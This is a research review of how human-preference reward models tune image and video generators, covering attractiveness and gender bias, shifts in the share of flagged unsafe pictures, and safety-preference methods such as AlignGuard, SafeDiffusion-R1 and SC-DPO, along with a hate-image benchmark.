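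Mannering and colleagues used the same method to test whether a reward can override the prompt. They prompted PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimized for the HPSv2.1 reward for 20 steps. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and the reward rose by about seven times its original standard deviation, even though the picture contradicted the request. Overriding the prompt in this way makes the model less useful as well as less varied, and the result is consistent with the low scores that deliberately unattractive art receives.

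In a smaller run with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, according to a classifier. Abdel Magid and colleagues saw many women become men with ImageReward, so the direction depends on the reward and the set-up. In each study, the reward changed a trait of the person that nobody had asked to change.

### Do reward models rank safe pictures above unsafe ones?

A direct test of whether reward models favour harmless pictures would give a model two pictures made from the same prompt, one harmless and one harmful, and count how often the harmless one scores higher. None of the experiments above does this. According to Mannering and colleagues, tests on MJ-Bench, a benchmark for reward models that judge generated pictures, found that these models can show racial and gender bias. But we can't infer from a model's bias, or lack of it, whether it penalises gore or nudity.

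Accuracy on ordinary preference data can't replace a direct test of whether a reward model prefers safe pictures. If 1% of the test pairs set a safe picture against an unsafe one, and PickScore got all of those wrong but predicted 70.5% of the other choices correctly, its overall accuracy would still be 69.8%. In Pick-a-Pic's test set of 500 examples, that 1% would be five pairs. PickScore would also be scored as correct for choosing an unsafe picture if the user had preferred it.

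The ImageReward paper reports, with examples, that its model selects pictures that fit the prompt better and avoid toxic content. The claim is plausible because annotators were asked about harmlessness. But in Abdel Magid and colleagues' search, ImageReward also raised the flagged rate more for women than for men on one of the three generators, so asking about harmlessness evidently did not remove every sexualised preference from the reward.

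A proper test would report results for ordinary and harm-seeking prompts separately, because a reward model could pass the test on ordinary prompts just by scoring the picture that fits the prompt higher. It should compare both the average scores and the highest-scoring pictures of each kind.

### Taste, prompts, ancestry and training pictures

These biases could come from the annotators' taste, the mix of prompts, the network the reward model started from, or the images annotators were shown. The best-supported explanation differs from one bias to another.

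Human taste is the best-supported explanation for the attractiveness bias. People showed the bias with real photographs, where no generator's mistakes could explain it. PickScore and HPSv2.1 show the same pattern, but CLIP, from which they are derived, does not. The LAION aesthetics predictor does not show it either. Mannering and colleagues treat that predictor as a model without human preference data, but it learned from people's ratings of single pictures, as Wu and colleagues describe. Human taste evidently does not produce the bias in every kind of data, and choosing between pictures may bring it out more than rating them one by one.

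The prompt mix seems less important for attractiveness, because HPSv2.1 shows the bias even more strongly than PickScore. Pick-a-Pic's prompts come straight from users, and Wu and colleagues found that prompts repeated more than 50 times account for 34.9% of its examples. If many of these asked for beautiful women, PickScore could have learned to treat beauty as a sign of a good match. For HPDv2, the developers removed style words from the prompts and added plain captions of photographs. The comparison is imperfect, because they trained HPSv2.1 on a revised dataset that they have not released.

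Prompts are a more plausible explanation for the sexualised pictures. Pick-a-Pic relied on a phrase list and bans to limit explicit material, but some remained, and the people who wrote the prompts also judged the results. PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, produced the largest rise in flagged pictures. HPDv2 had stricter filters, and ImageRewardDB's annotators assessed harmlessness. We would expect this order if users' requests for explicit pictures had shaped PickScore, but the evidence is only suggestive because there are so few reward models and they differ in many other ways. Training the same network on Pick-a-Pic with and without the explicit examples would be a much better test.

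The pretrained models that reward models are built on probably explain much of the link with occupations. Abdel Magid and colleagues also found the link in CLIP and VQAScore, which were trained on pictures and text without any preference data. A model trained on web images in which most nurses are women would score a woman as a better match for "nurse" even without preference training. The pretrained models are a poor explanation for the preference for White faces, which was strongest in HPS, built on CLIP, and ImageReward, built on BLIP, but weaker in PickScore, which is also built on CLIP.

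New labels can also override a bias that a reward model inherits from its base network. Cai and colleagues trained two reward models from the same CLIP network on 2.94 million pairs of generated pictures. Each pair showed a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The man was always labelled the winner for one model, and the woman for the other. CLIP itself scored men 0.07 standard deviations lower than women. The first model scored them 1.53 higher and the second 0.74 lower, and these preferences carried over into video generators tuned on the models. Real annotators are much less consistent than these artificial labels, so the experiment shows that labels can create a bias but doesn't establish that they created the existing biases.

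Evidence from people's actual choices is weaker. Cai and colleagues compared pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman. HPDv2's annotators leaned towards men for 18 of 26 activities, and Pick-a-Pic's users leaned towards women for 11 of 18. If each activity were equally likely to lean either way, a result at least as lopsided in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time for HPDv2 and 24% for Pick-a-Pic. The HPDv2 result is suggestive and agrees with HPSv2.0's preference for men, but the Pick-a-Pic result could easily be chance.

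Cai and colleagues also report that images of White people made up 43% of the preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, more than images of any other group. This may reflect the generators' training pictures as much as the annotators' taste. Generators often draw White people when the prompt does not specify a race, so images of White people would win many comparisons even if annotators ignored race. Generators may also draw White people with fewer mistakes because more of the training pictures show them, in which case annotators who cared only about quality would still prefer those images. To test whether annotators favor a race, researchers would have to take pairs in which the same generator drew people of two races equally well, and count which one won.

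## Models tuned on general preferences, before and after

Tuning a generator on general preferences produces pictures that people like better, but its effect on how often the pictures are unsafe is much less certain. The most direct measurement, from 2024, found slightly more flagged pictures after tuning, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that tuning changes who appears in the output is stronger, though most of it comes from video.

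### How much better the pictures get

Diffusion-DPO, the 2023 method that trains a generator directly on recorded choices, became a standard comparison for later work. Li and colleagues compared it with their own Diffusion-KTO, which learns from single pictures marked as liked or disliked. Both methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained on Pick-a-Pic. Paid raters saw two pictures side by side without knowing which model made each one. They preferred Diffusion-KTO's picture to the base model's 75% of the time, and to Diffusion-DPO's 69% of the time.

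Those two figures give a rough estimate of how much DPO improved on the base model. KTO's odds of winning were 3 to 1 against the base model and about 2.2 to 1 against DPO. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO would beat the base model about 57% of the time. The study collected only 300 responses, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Automated scores give a similar estimate. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average PickScore of 20.92 for the base model and 21.30 for DPO on prompts from the HPDv2 benchmark. Under PickScore's formula, that gap of 0.38 gives DPO a predicted win rate of 59%.

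Their own method, Diffusion-DRO, needs only 500 example pictures. They took the ones that HPSv2 scored highest in Pick-a-Pic's training set, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce pictures more like those and less like its own current output. Raters preferred the result to the base model's pictures on 75% of 60 prompts. Wu and colleagues collected 35 votes per prompt and counted a bare majority as a win, so this figure isn't comparable to KTO's 75%. Automated scores were mixed. ImageReward scored DRO's picture above the base model's 88% of the time, but CLIP, which measures only how well a picture matches the prompt, did so 47% to 48% of the time.

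Newer generators have improved most on tasks with a right answer. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods, Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of lettering in pictures from 59% to 92%, alongside its gain on GenEval. A later method, DenseGRPO, credits each noise-removal step with the change in reward it caused. It reaches a PickScore of 23.1 against Flow-GRPO's 22.5, a gap that predicts its picture would be preferred about 65% of the time. SuperFlow, also later, generates more pictures for prompts whose rewards vary widely. It beat Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by 4.6% to 47.2%, depending on the measure, with 5% to 56% of the usual training steps.

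PickScore estimates human preferences, and a generator can be tuned to score higher without producing images people prefer, so these later gains are weaker evidence of what people want than the raters' choices are. The small benchmark gain for Qwen-Image-2.0 suggests that a strong base model may have less room to improve. None of these headline results measures how often a model produces unsafe images.

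### Flagged pictures before and after

Li and colleagues knew that Pick-a-Pic contained explicit material, so they checked how training on it had affected the generated pictures. They generated pictures from the Pick-a-Pic test prompts and the more strictly filtered HPSv2 test prompts, then ran a CLIP-based checker that flags content as not safe for work.

| Generator | Flagged on Pick-a-Pic prompts | Flagged on HPSv2 prompts |
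|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| After Diffusion-KTO | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| After Diffusion-DPO | 5.8% | 1.3% |

Li and colleagues call the increase marginal. In relative terms, DPO raised the flagged rate by about 30% on both sets of prompts, as the odds calculation predicts if annotators slightly prefer unsafe pictures. The rate rose in all four comparisons, but these are not independent because they share a base model, a training set and a checker.

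Whether the difference is real depends on how many pictures the checker saw. For a test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

pictures. With p₁ = 0.044 and p₂ = 0.058, n is about 3,900. The smaller rise from 4.4% to 5.4% would need about 7,300 pictures per model, and the rise from 1.0% to 1.3% nearly 20,000.

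Li and colleagues do not say how many pictures they checked. Their other tests on Pick-a-Pic prompts used 2,500 per model, five for each of 500 prompts. If they checked that many for safety, DPO would differ significantly from the base model (p = 0.02), but KTO would not (p = 0.10). If they checked only one picture per prompt, the counts would be 22 for the base model, 27 for KTO and 29 for DPO, and chance could easily explain the seven-picture gap between DPO and the base model (p = 0.3). All three percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 500, which is weak evidence for the smaller sample, because rounding would produce that pattern one time in eight even if the sample were larger.

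These p-values are calculated as if every picture were independent. Five pictures from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 2,500 pictures would carry less information than 2,500 independent ones. But all the models received the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison, which Li and colleagues don't report, could detect smaller changes.

The result is therefore weak evidence that training on Pick-a-Pic makes a generator less safe, but better evidence that general-preference tuning doesn't make pictures much safer. Even with only 500 pictures per model, the 95% confidence interval for DPO's effect on the flagged rate runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 4.1, so DPO is unlikely to have halved the rate.

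The increase for DPO could also come from errors by the checker. Tuning changes the style of the pictures, and if that made the checker wrongly flag an extra 1.5% of harmless ones, it would account for the whole increase. Nobody appears to have looked through the flagged pictures for such errors. The test also used only prompts that people had written for general use, with no set of harm-seeking prompts.

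There seems to be no published replication on SDXL, FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Qwen-Image, so the effect of general-preference tuning on the unsafe rate of current models is unknown. Li and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 but give no flagged rates for it. Wu and colleagues warn that their generator might produce explicit pictures because its examples came from Pick-a-Pic, but they do not measure how often it does. Abdel Magid and colleagues found sexualised pictures by searching for high PickScores, which is consistent with the KTO appendix, but they did not tune the generators.

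### Who appears in tuned videos

The evidence on representational harm is more detailed. Cai and colleagues tracked how gender and ethnicity were represented in the preference data, the reward models, and the output of tuned video generators. The reward models were the ones used for still images, and they scored the videos frame by frame.

The prompts covered the same 42 activities as the reward-model tests. Each began "A person is", followed by the activity and a setting, such as baking cookies in a cosy kitchen. A second set of 294 prompts added one of the seven ethnic groups, as in "an East Asian person". Each generator made ten videos per prompt. Three vision-language models labelled the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video, and a majority vote decided the label. On 400 videos, these labels had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgements of gender and 0.73 with human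 judgements of ethnicity, so the gender results are more reliable.

The reward model HPSv2.0 favoured men, as did HPDv2's annotators. PickScore slightly favoured women, as did Pick-a-Pic's users and HPSv2.1. Cai and colleagues tuned a faster version of the video generator VideoCrafter2 separately on each reward model.

In the table, the share of men comes from the prompts that named an ethnic group, and the other columns come from the 420 videos whose prompts said only "a person".

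| Generator | Share of men | White people | Middle Eastern people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 374 | 34 | 12 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.0 | 96% | 364 | 56 | 0 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 61% | 390 | 30 | 0 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 69% | 371 | 36 | 13 |

The share of men moved in the direction of each reward model's preference, and all three changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001). HPSv2.0 worsened the generator's existing gender imbalance. HPSv2.1 and PickScore brought it much closer to an even split, so general-preference tuning can reduce a bias as well as strengthen it. The changes also differed between groups. With HPSv2.1, the share of men among Indian people fell from 93% to 57%, while with PickScore, the share among Latino people fell only from 93% to 86%.

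However, a stronger preference did not produce a larger shift. HPSv2.0 had by far the stronger preference, and tuning on it multiplied the odds of generating a man by 2.4. HPSv2.1 leaned only slightly towards women, and its lean was not significantly different from CLIP's, yet tuning on it divided those odds by almost six. Anyone auditing HPSv2.1 by its average scores would have expected little change.

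One possible explanation is that tuning moves a model towards the highest scores, not the average ones. HPSv2.1 rewards attractive faces, and in Mannering and colleagues' experiment, tuning on it made faces in still images more feminine. The video generator may have shifted towards depicting women for the same reason, but no experiment has tested this.

The scores published by Cai and colleagues imply that HPSv2.0 reduced the number of videos showing White people only slightly, from 374 to 364 out of 420. They report a large drop in over-representation, from 0.64 to 0.37 on a scale where zero means an even share. They define the score as a group's share minus one seventh, so it could never be lower than −0.14, yet some of the published scores are as low as −0.37. These scores are possible only if the calculation subtracted an even share among the groups that actually appeared, and fewer groups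 appeared after tuning. Undoing that subtraction gives whole numbers of videos, which add up to 420 in every row of the table.

Only 12 videos showed people who were neither White nor Middle Eastern before tuning, and none did after tuning on HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1. But Cai and colleagues found no significant change in overall ethnic diversity with any of the three reward models, so the safest conclusion is that the generator showed mostly White people both before and after tuning.

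They also compared two finished, publicly available video generators with their base models. InstructVideo, tuned on HPSv2.0, showed slightly more men than its base model (76% against 74%), a difference that could be due to chance. T2V-Turbo showed 92% men against 88% for its base model, VideoCrafter2 (p = 0.009), even though it was tuned partly on HPSv2.1, which had sharply reduced the share of men in the controlled experiment. But T2V-Turbo's developers also used two other reward models and trained it to generate videos in fewer steps, so knowing one reward model is evidently not enough to predict what a finished generator will show.

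### Changing the labels on purpose

If preference data cause these shifts, different data should be able to reverse them. Cai and colleagues tested this with the two artificial reward models described earlier, one trained to favour men and one to favour women. Both training sets used the same pictures, 100 of men and 100 of women for each activity and ethnic group, plus about 538,000 pairs without faces from HPDv2.

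Tuning the same video generator on the first reward model raised the share of men in its videos from 90% to 98%, while tuning it on the second lowered the share to 65%. Since only the labels differed, this is the strongest evidence in the study that preference data can bias the output. The starting point still mattered, because even labels that favoured women every time left men in nearly two thirds of the videos. Relative to the strength of each reward model's preference, videos of people sleeping, stretching and reading changed the most.

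Cai and colleagues suggest that developers could use this method to correct a biased generator by mixing the two kinds of pairs until the output is balanced. They argue that a neutral reward model would not work because it would reinforce the existing imbalance. That seems too strong, since by the odds calculation a reward that treated men and women identically would leave the imbalance unchanged. But they are right that such a reward would not remove the imbalance, so a developer who wants a different balance has to choose one and build it into the data.

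Much of this probably applies to still pictures too. The reward models learned from still pictures and scored single frames, and the base generator's tendency to show men does not seem to come from video. Cai and colleagues suspect that this bias came from the underlying image model, because women slightly outnumbered men in these activities in WebVid-10M, the video collection they examined. Mannering and colleagues' experiments with still faces also produced similar results for gender.

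The exact figures for video are unlikely to carry over to image generators. An image generator that already drew equal numbers of men and women could end up drawing mostly women after tuning on HPSv2.1, so the same reward could correct one generator and bias another. The image and video results also agree less on race. Mannering and colleagues found that a PickScore-tuned image generator turned many non-White faces White, whereas the number of White people in the videos barely changed. Another finding applies only to video. After tuning on HPSv2.0, the person's apparent gender stayed the same in every sampled frame of 98% of videos, up from 89%, which makes the videos look better but also makes a stereotype look less like an error.

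### Would cleaner data solve the problem?

The Diffusion-KTO figures may reflect explicit pictures in the dataset, since a generator that learns from such pictures may learn to make more of them. Li and colleagues stress that their method would work with any set of preferences. Wu and colleagues recommend filtering out explicit content before training, but did not try this.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their filter, FiFA, gives each pair in Pick-a-Pic the score

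m + α × q + γ × log d,

where m is the gap between the two pictures' rewards, q is a language model's rating of the prompt, and d measures how far the prompt is from similar ones in the dataset. The rating q covers clarity, suitable difficulty and the absence of harmful content. The weights α and γ set how much prompt quality and variety count. Training then uses only the top-scoring pairs, less than 0.5% of the data.

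On neutral prompts, filtering the training data more than halved the harmfulness of the output compared with training on the full dataset. Raters also preferred the filtered version of SDXL to the one trained on the full dataset by 17%. So developers may be able to make pictures less harmful without making them less popular.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of cleaning, though, because FiFA also cuts the dataset to a tiny fraction of its size, favours pairs with a clear winner and spreads the prompts more widely. A generator trained on less data may stay closer to the base model. The halving is also relative to full-data training, so it does not show that the filtered generator was safer than the base model, which is the comparison needed to test whether preference tuning improves safety.

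Removing noisy labels can also lower the quality of the prompts in a dataset. When Yang and colleagues selected pairs only by the reward gap, which is meant to filter out such labels, the average prompt rating fell from 6.81 to 5.71 out of 10. The pairs with the clearest winners tended to have worse prompts. When they gave prompt quality a strong weight, the average rose to 8.30. A developer who removes ambiguous choices could therefore end up with a larger share of harmful prompts. FiFA rates the prompt, not the pictures, so it would keep a harmless request for which users had chosen the more sexualised picture.

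Safety can also change before preference tuning, when the base model learns from captioned pictures. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made fewer sexual pictures than version 1.5 and attributed this to a filter that removed adult content from version 2.1's training data. SDXL made no unsafe pictures in the same evaluation, although its developers had not disclosed any safety measures, so differences between versions can have causes that outsiders cannot see.

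The reply is much less convincing for stereotypes. HPDv2's prompts had passed a safety filter, yet HPSv2.0, which learned from that dataset, made the video generator's bias towards men worse. A picture of a man baking cookies isn't explicit, so a filter for explicit content would not normally remove it.

To test whether the explicit pairs in Pick-a-Pic raise the unsafe rate, researchers could tune copies of one generator on three versions of the dataset: the full set, one without the explicit pairs, and one with the same number of pairs removed at random. All three copies would train for the same number of steps and be tested on the same prompts as the base model. If only removing the explicit pairs brought the unsafe rate back to the base model's level, those pairs would be the cause of the increase. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the Diffusion-KTO appendix would take about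 3,900 pictures from each generator, which would cost little compared with the training.

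## Models tuned on safety preferences

When the training data label the harmless picture as the better one, preference tuning reduces the number of unsafe pictures a generator makes from prompts that seek harmful content, often by half or more. But people chose few of these labels. In most of the experiments, software wrote the prompts, made the pictures and labeled the better one.

Tuning for safety uses the same training methods. In DPO, the harmless picture is the winner and the harmful one is the loser. In GRPO, the reward has to be higher for harmless pictures. Either way Δ, the reward gap between unsafe and safe pictures, becomes negative, so the odds of an unsafe picture should fall. Small safety trials began in 2023, when Clark and colleagues tried DRaFT and Yang and colleagues tried D3PO. Larger training sets built for safety followed from late 2024.

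### How AlignGuard makes its pairs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard* (first called SafetyDPO, a name later papers often use), built a training set without human annotators. They took 723 harmful concepts from an earlier dataset, in the same seven categories as I2P. They instructed a language model to write short offensive, violent or sexual captions around each concept. A language model then rewrote each caption without the harmful part, and the generator they wanted to tune made a picture from each version. The resulting dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

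Suppose the harmful caption p_U describes someone attacking a nurse, and the rewritten caption p_S describes someone thanking her. Call the two pictures x_U and x_S. Training minimises the sum of two DPO losses:

L_DPO(x_S beats x_U, given p_U) + L_DPO(x_S beats x_U, given p_S).

The loss for p_U trains the generator to produce the harmless picture when given the harmful caption. On its own, it also rewards the generator for ignoring prompts. The loss for p_S counters this by training the generator to associate the harmless picture with the caption that describes it. When Liu and colleagues left out the loss for p_S, 16% of pictures from harmful captions were inappropriate instead of 7%. The pictures also matched ordinary prompts less well (a CLIPScore of 30.78 instead of 32.32).

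Language models usually learn to refuse harmful requests, so Liu and colleagues also tried using refusals as the preferred picture in training. When the preferred picture was plain black, 21% of outputs were inappropriate and image quality fell sharply. When it was the harmful picture with a warning sign over it, 16% were inappropriate. A harmless picture of a similar scene worked better, perhaps because it shows the generator what to draw instead.

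The study always labels the picture from the rewritten caption as the winner, without a person comparing the two. But harmful captions often fail to produce harmful pictures. Q16 and NudeNet, the study's two image classifiers, flagged only 51% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the harmful test captions. If the rate is similar for the training captions, the losing picture in about half the pairs is one the classifiers would not have flagged, and the training still pushes the generator away from it.

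The winning picture will often be more cheerful than the losing one as well as less harmful, because the rewriting instructions call for "a very positive statement". DPO doesn't identify which difference is intended, so a generator could lower its loss by learning to avoid grief, anger and darkness along with blood and nudity.

### Separate experts and how they merge

Liu and colleagues trained a separate expert for each category because training on every category at once worked less well. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Each expert took about two hours to train on one graphics card for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for the larger SDXL.

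Running seven experts side by side would slow down generation, so Liu and colleagues combined them with a procedure they call Co-Merge. They ran 100 harmful prompts through the generator with each expert in turn and recorded how strongly every neuron in the added weights responded. If the violence expert gave the strongest response at a particular neuron for more prompts than any other expert, the merged version copied that neuron from the violence expert. The merged expert left 7% of pictures inappropriate. A single expert trained on all the categories left about 20%. (The paper prints an average of 16% for it, but the seven category rates run from 16% to 22%.)

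The experts were less specialised than this design assumes. The hate expert cut inappropriate pictures on sexual prompts from 54% to 11%, while the expert trained on sexual content reduced them only to 16%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, since hateful captions can include sexual slurs and both violence and self-harm involve blood. Alternatively, every expert may have learned to make pictures more wholesome in general. Testing the experts on prompts for sad but harmless scenes would help distinguish these explanations.

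### What AlignGuard achieved

The merged expert worked on all three generators that Liu and colleagues tuned. They measured FID and CLIPScore on harmless MS-COCO captions.

| Generator | Inappropriate on CoProV2 | Inappropriate on I2P | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 69.77 → 70.96 | 33.52 → 32.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 70.45 → 71.99 | 34.99 → 34.13 |
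| SDXL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 68.90 → 75.20 | 35.60 → 34.67 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuning cut the odds of an inappropriate picture by a factor of about 14 on CoProV2 but only 4.5 on I2P. I2P is the harder test because people wrote its prompts, in a style unlike the training captions. Tuning also helped with 200 concepts missing from the training data, where the rate of inappropriate pictures fell from 41% to 6%. On four kinds of attack prompt, which look innocent but lead to harmful pictures, the rate fell from 43–67% to 7–12%.

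A rate of 7% on harmful captions leaves little room for improvement, because the same judges flagged 6% of the pictures that the base model made from harmless MS-COCO captions. When Liu and colleagues gave each expert more trainable weights, the rate on harmful captions fell to 3%, and CLIPScore fell to 30.99. Because 3% is below the base model's rate on harmless captions, the generator has probably started to avoid harmless content that the judges flag.

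A generator can also produce few inappropriate pictures because it no longer follows prompts. Liu and colleagues used UCE, a method that edits a model's weights to erase named concepts, to remove all 723 concepts at once. Only 2% of the resulting pictures were inappropriate, but CLIPScore dropped from 33.52 to 3.06, so the pictures had almost nothing to do with the prompts. AlignGuard avoided this collapse and also preserved variety. The average visual difference between outputs, measured by LPIPS, stayed at 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell from 0.62 to 0.59 for SDXL.

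One test suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. With 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training data, the inappropriate rate was 10%, 16%, 17% and 7%. The rate rose with each increase in data until the full set brought it down, though Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that more data helps. Differences of a few points between design choices could therefore be chance, but the 25-point fall on I2P is too large to explain that way.

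### Other groups test AlignGuard

Two groups tested AlignGuard against their own methods and got conflicting results: Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, and Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

| Who tested it | Generator | Prompts | Inappropriate before | After |
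|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | I2P | 36% | 11% |
| Ruan and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | I2P, sexual prompts | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | I2P | 38.0% | 32.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | SDXL | I2P | 31% | 8% |
| Lei and colleagues | SDXL | I2P | 31.2% | 29.6% |

Ruan and colleagues found nearly the same proportional fall as the original paper, while Lei and colleagues found almost none on SDXL. The judges probably don't explain the difference, because Lei and colleagues also used Q16 and NudeNet and got similar rates for the untuned generators. Lei and colleagues may have used different AlignGuard weights or applied them more weakly. Both groups had a reason to want AlignGuard to do badly, so the favourable result from Ruan and colleagues is the more convincing of the two.

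AlignGuard's resistance to attacks also looks weaker in outside tests. Yousaf and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with sexual prompts, most of them adversarial, and on average 36.5% of the prompts still produced nudity. On one of the prompt sets, SneakyPrompt, AlignGuard lowered the attack success rate from 21.8% to 8.9%. Liu and colleagues reported a larger drop, from 57% to 9%, on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

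### Steering a reward towards safety

AlignGuard learns from a fixed set of pictures. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GRPO, in which the generator makes new pictures throughout training and learns from their scores. The method needs no safety pairs and trains no safety classifier. Its reward comes from HPSv2, the general-preference model, with one change for harmful prompts.

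Call HPSv2's lists of numbers for the prompt and the picture z_T and z_I, both scaled to length 1, so that the ordinary score is z_I · z_T. Kumar and colleagues wrote a few safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and a few unsafe ones. They averaged the numbers for each kind of phrase, subtracted the unsafe average from the safe one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction v. A prompt counts as unsafe if z_T · v is negative, and its pictures then get the steered reward

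r = z_I · (z_T + αv) / ‖z_T + αv‖, with α = 0.5.

The generator still receives the original harmful prompt, but its score depends on how well its image matches a more wholesome version of that prompt.

Multiplied out, the reward has the numerator z_I · z_T + α (z_I · v), which is the ordinary score for fit to the prompt plus half the picture's safety score. The denominator is the same for every picture made from one prompt, and GRPO removes this common factor when it compares the pictures in a group. The steered reward therefore amounts to a general-preference score plus a safety score.

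Suppose a harmful picture scores 0.30 for fit to the prompt and −0.10 for safety, and a harmless one scores 0.25 and 0.05. Ordinary HPSv2 scores the harmful picture higher. With steering at α = 0.5, the harmless one scores higher, by 0.275 to 0.25. If the harmful picture's fit were 0.35, its total would be 0.30 and it would rank first again. α therefore sets how much fit the generator should give up for safety.

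Kumar and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 using about 1,900 harmful prompts, all requests for nudity written by the chatbot Grok, and about 7,100 harmless prompts similar to those in GenEval. The share of I2P pictures that Q16 flagged fell from 48.9% to 18.07%, and NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 646 to 31.

Another version, which used only the unsafe phrases, lowered the count to 15 but left 33.43% of pictures inappropriate. The paper's abstract lists 18.07% and 15 together, although no single version achieved both. The gap between 31 and 15 matters little because NudeNet also counts feet, bellies and armpits. Without those, the count fell from 304 to 4 in the main version and to 3 in the other. Visible bellies fell from 171 to 9, so the tuned generator may also depict swimmers and dancers poorly.

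Flagged pictures became rarer in every I2P category, even though the harmful training prompts were all about nudity. For violence, the rate fell from 46.3% to 17.3%. Some transfer is expected because the safe phrases describe wholesome pictures in general. But Q16 and HPSv2 both build on CLIP, so a generator that learns to score well on one may also score well on the other without its pictures being equally harmless to a human viewer. NudeNet isn't built on CLIP, so it independently supports the result for nudity, but the result for violence has no independent support.

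Kumar and colleagues also report that the overall GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Most of this gain seems to come from training on prompts similar to GenEval's, since training on the nudity prompts alone raised the score only to 44.12%. Drawing two named objects together improved most (39.65% to 61.36%), while counting became slightly worse. FID on ordinary captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated pictures, which differ from the photographs FID compares against. HPSv2's own preferences could have a similar effect, because the steered reward still includes HPSv2.

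When Kumar and colleagues tested a simpler reward without steering, which only penalised pictures for matching harmful prompts, nudity almost vanished, but the generator began producing structureless images that matched no prompt at all. FID rose from 90.91 to 167.49 in that test, compared with 98.52 for the steered reward.

### Adding a safety cost to human taste

Ruan and colleagues combine taste and safety openly. Their method, safety-constrained DPO (SC-DPO), scores each picture as

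R_λ = R − λC,

where R is its PickScore, C is a safety cost and λ sets the weight of safety. The picture with the higher R_λ becomes the winner, and ordinary Diffusion-DPO does the rest. Human choices therefore enter through PickScore. Because Abdel Magid and colleagues found that PickScore can favour sexualised pictures, the safety cost sometimes has to outweigh the taste score.

A small network on top of CLIP's image encoder computes the safety cost. To train it, Ruan and colleagues put together 80,000 pairs of generated pictures and had GPT-4o decide which pictures were harmful and which picture in each pair was more harmful. They added a term that keeps the costs of harmless pictures close together, so that small differences in cost don't override people's taste.

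The winner and loser in the 10,000 training pairs are more similar than in AlignGuard's. For 7,000 pairs, SDXL first made a harmful picture from a real user's prompt. GPT-4 then replaced the harmful words in the prompt with safe ones, and SDXL edited the picture to match, which preserved much of its composition. The other 3,000 pairs come from Pick-a-Pic and contain two harmless pictures each.

On I2P, SC-DPO cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's rate of inappropriate images from 35.49% to 17.07%. It also did better than AlignGuard on scores meant to predict human taste. On ordinary Pick-a-Pic prompts, the average ImageReward score was 0.161 for the base model, −0.106 for AlignGuard and 0.282 for SC-DPO. The average PickScores, in the same order, were 20.5, 20.1 and 20.4. PickScore's formula predicts that people would prefer AlignGuard's picture to the base model's about 40% of the time and SC-DPO's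 about 48% of the time, but no people took part in this comparison.

SC-DPO did worse than the base model on prompts about illegal activity, where the inappropriate rate nearly doubled, from 10.18% to 19.81%. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of such material in the training data, but a shortage would better explain a lack of improvement than a rise. The base model's rate may be unusually low, since all three rival methods in the same table also had higher rates, and Kumar and colleagues measured 40% for the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4, though with Q16 alone.

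The safety weight λ controls a trade-off between safety and fit to the prompt. In a separate test, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered the inappropriate rate from 26.0% to 22.1% with almost no drop in CLIPScore. Raising it further to 0.25 lowered the rate only to 21.5%, and CLIPScore fell from 26.46 to 25.97. The lowest weight tested was 0.05. A run with λ = 0 would have tuned the model on general preferences alone, using the same pictures and algorithm, and so isolated the effect of the safety labels.

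### Hateful prompts

Most safety tests focus mainly on nudity and violence, but Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) studied hateful pictures of people in *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*. Their benchmark, DETONATE, uses about 25,000 prompts from collections of hate speech about race, gender and disability. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney made ten pictures for each prompt. Vision-language models labeled the visibly hateful pictures, and two people checked the labels. Agreement between the people and the models was high (0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Each of the roughly 100,000 training pairs contains one hateful picture and one without visible hate.

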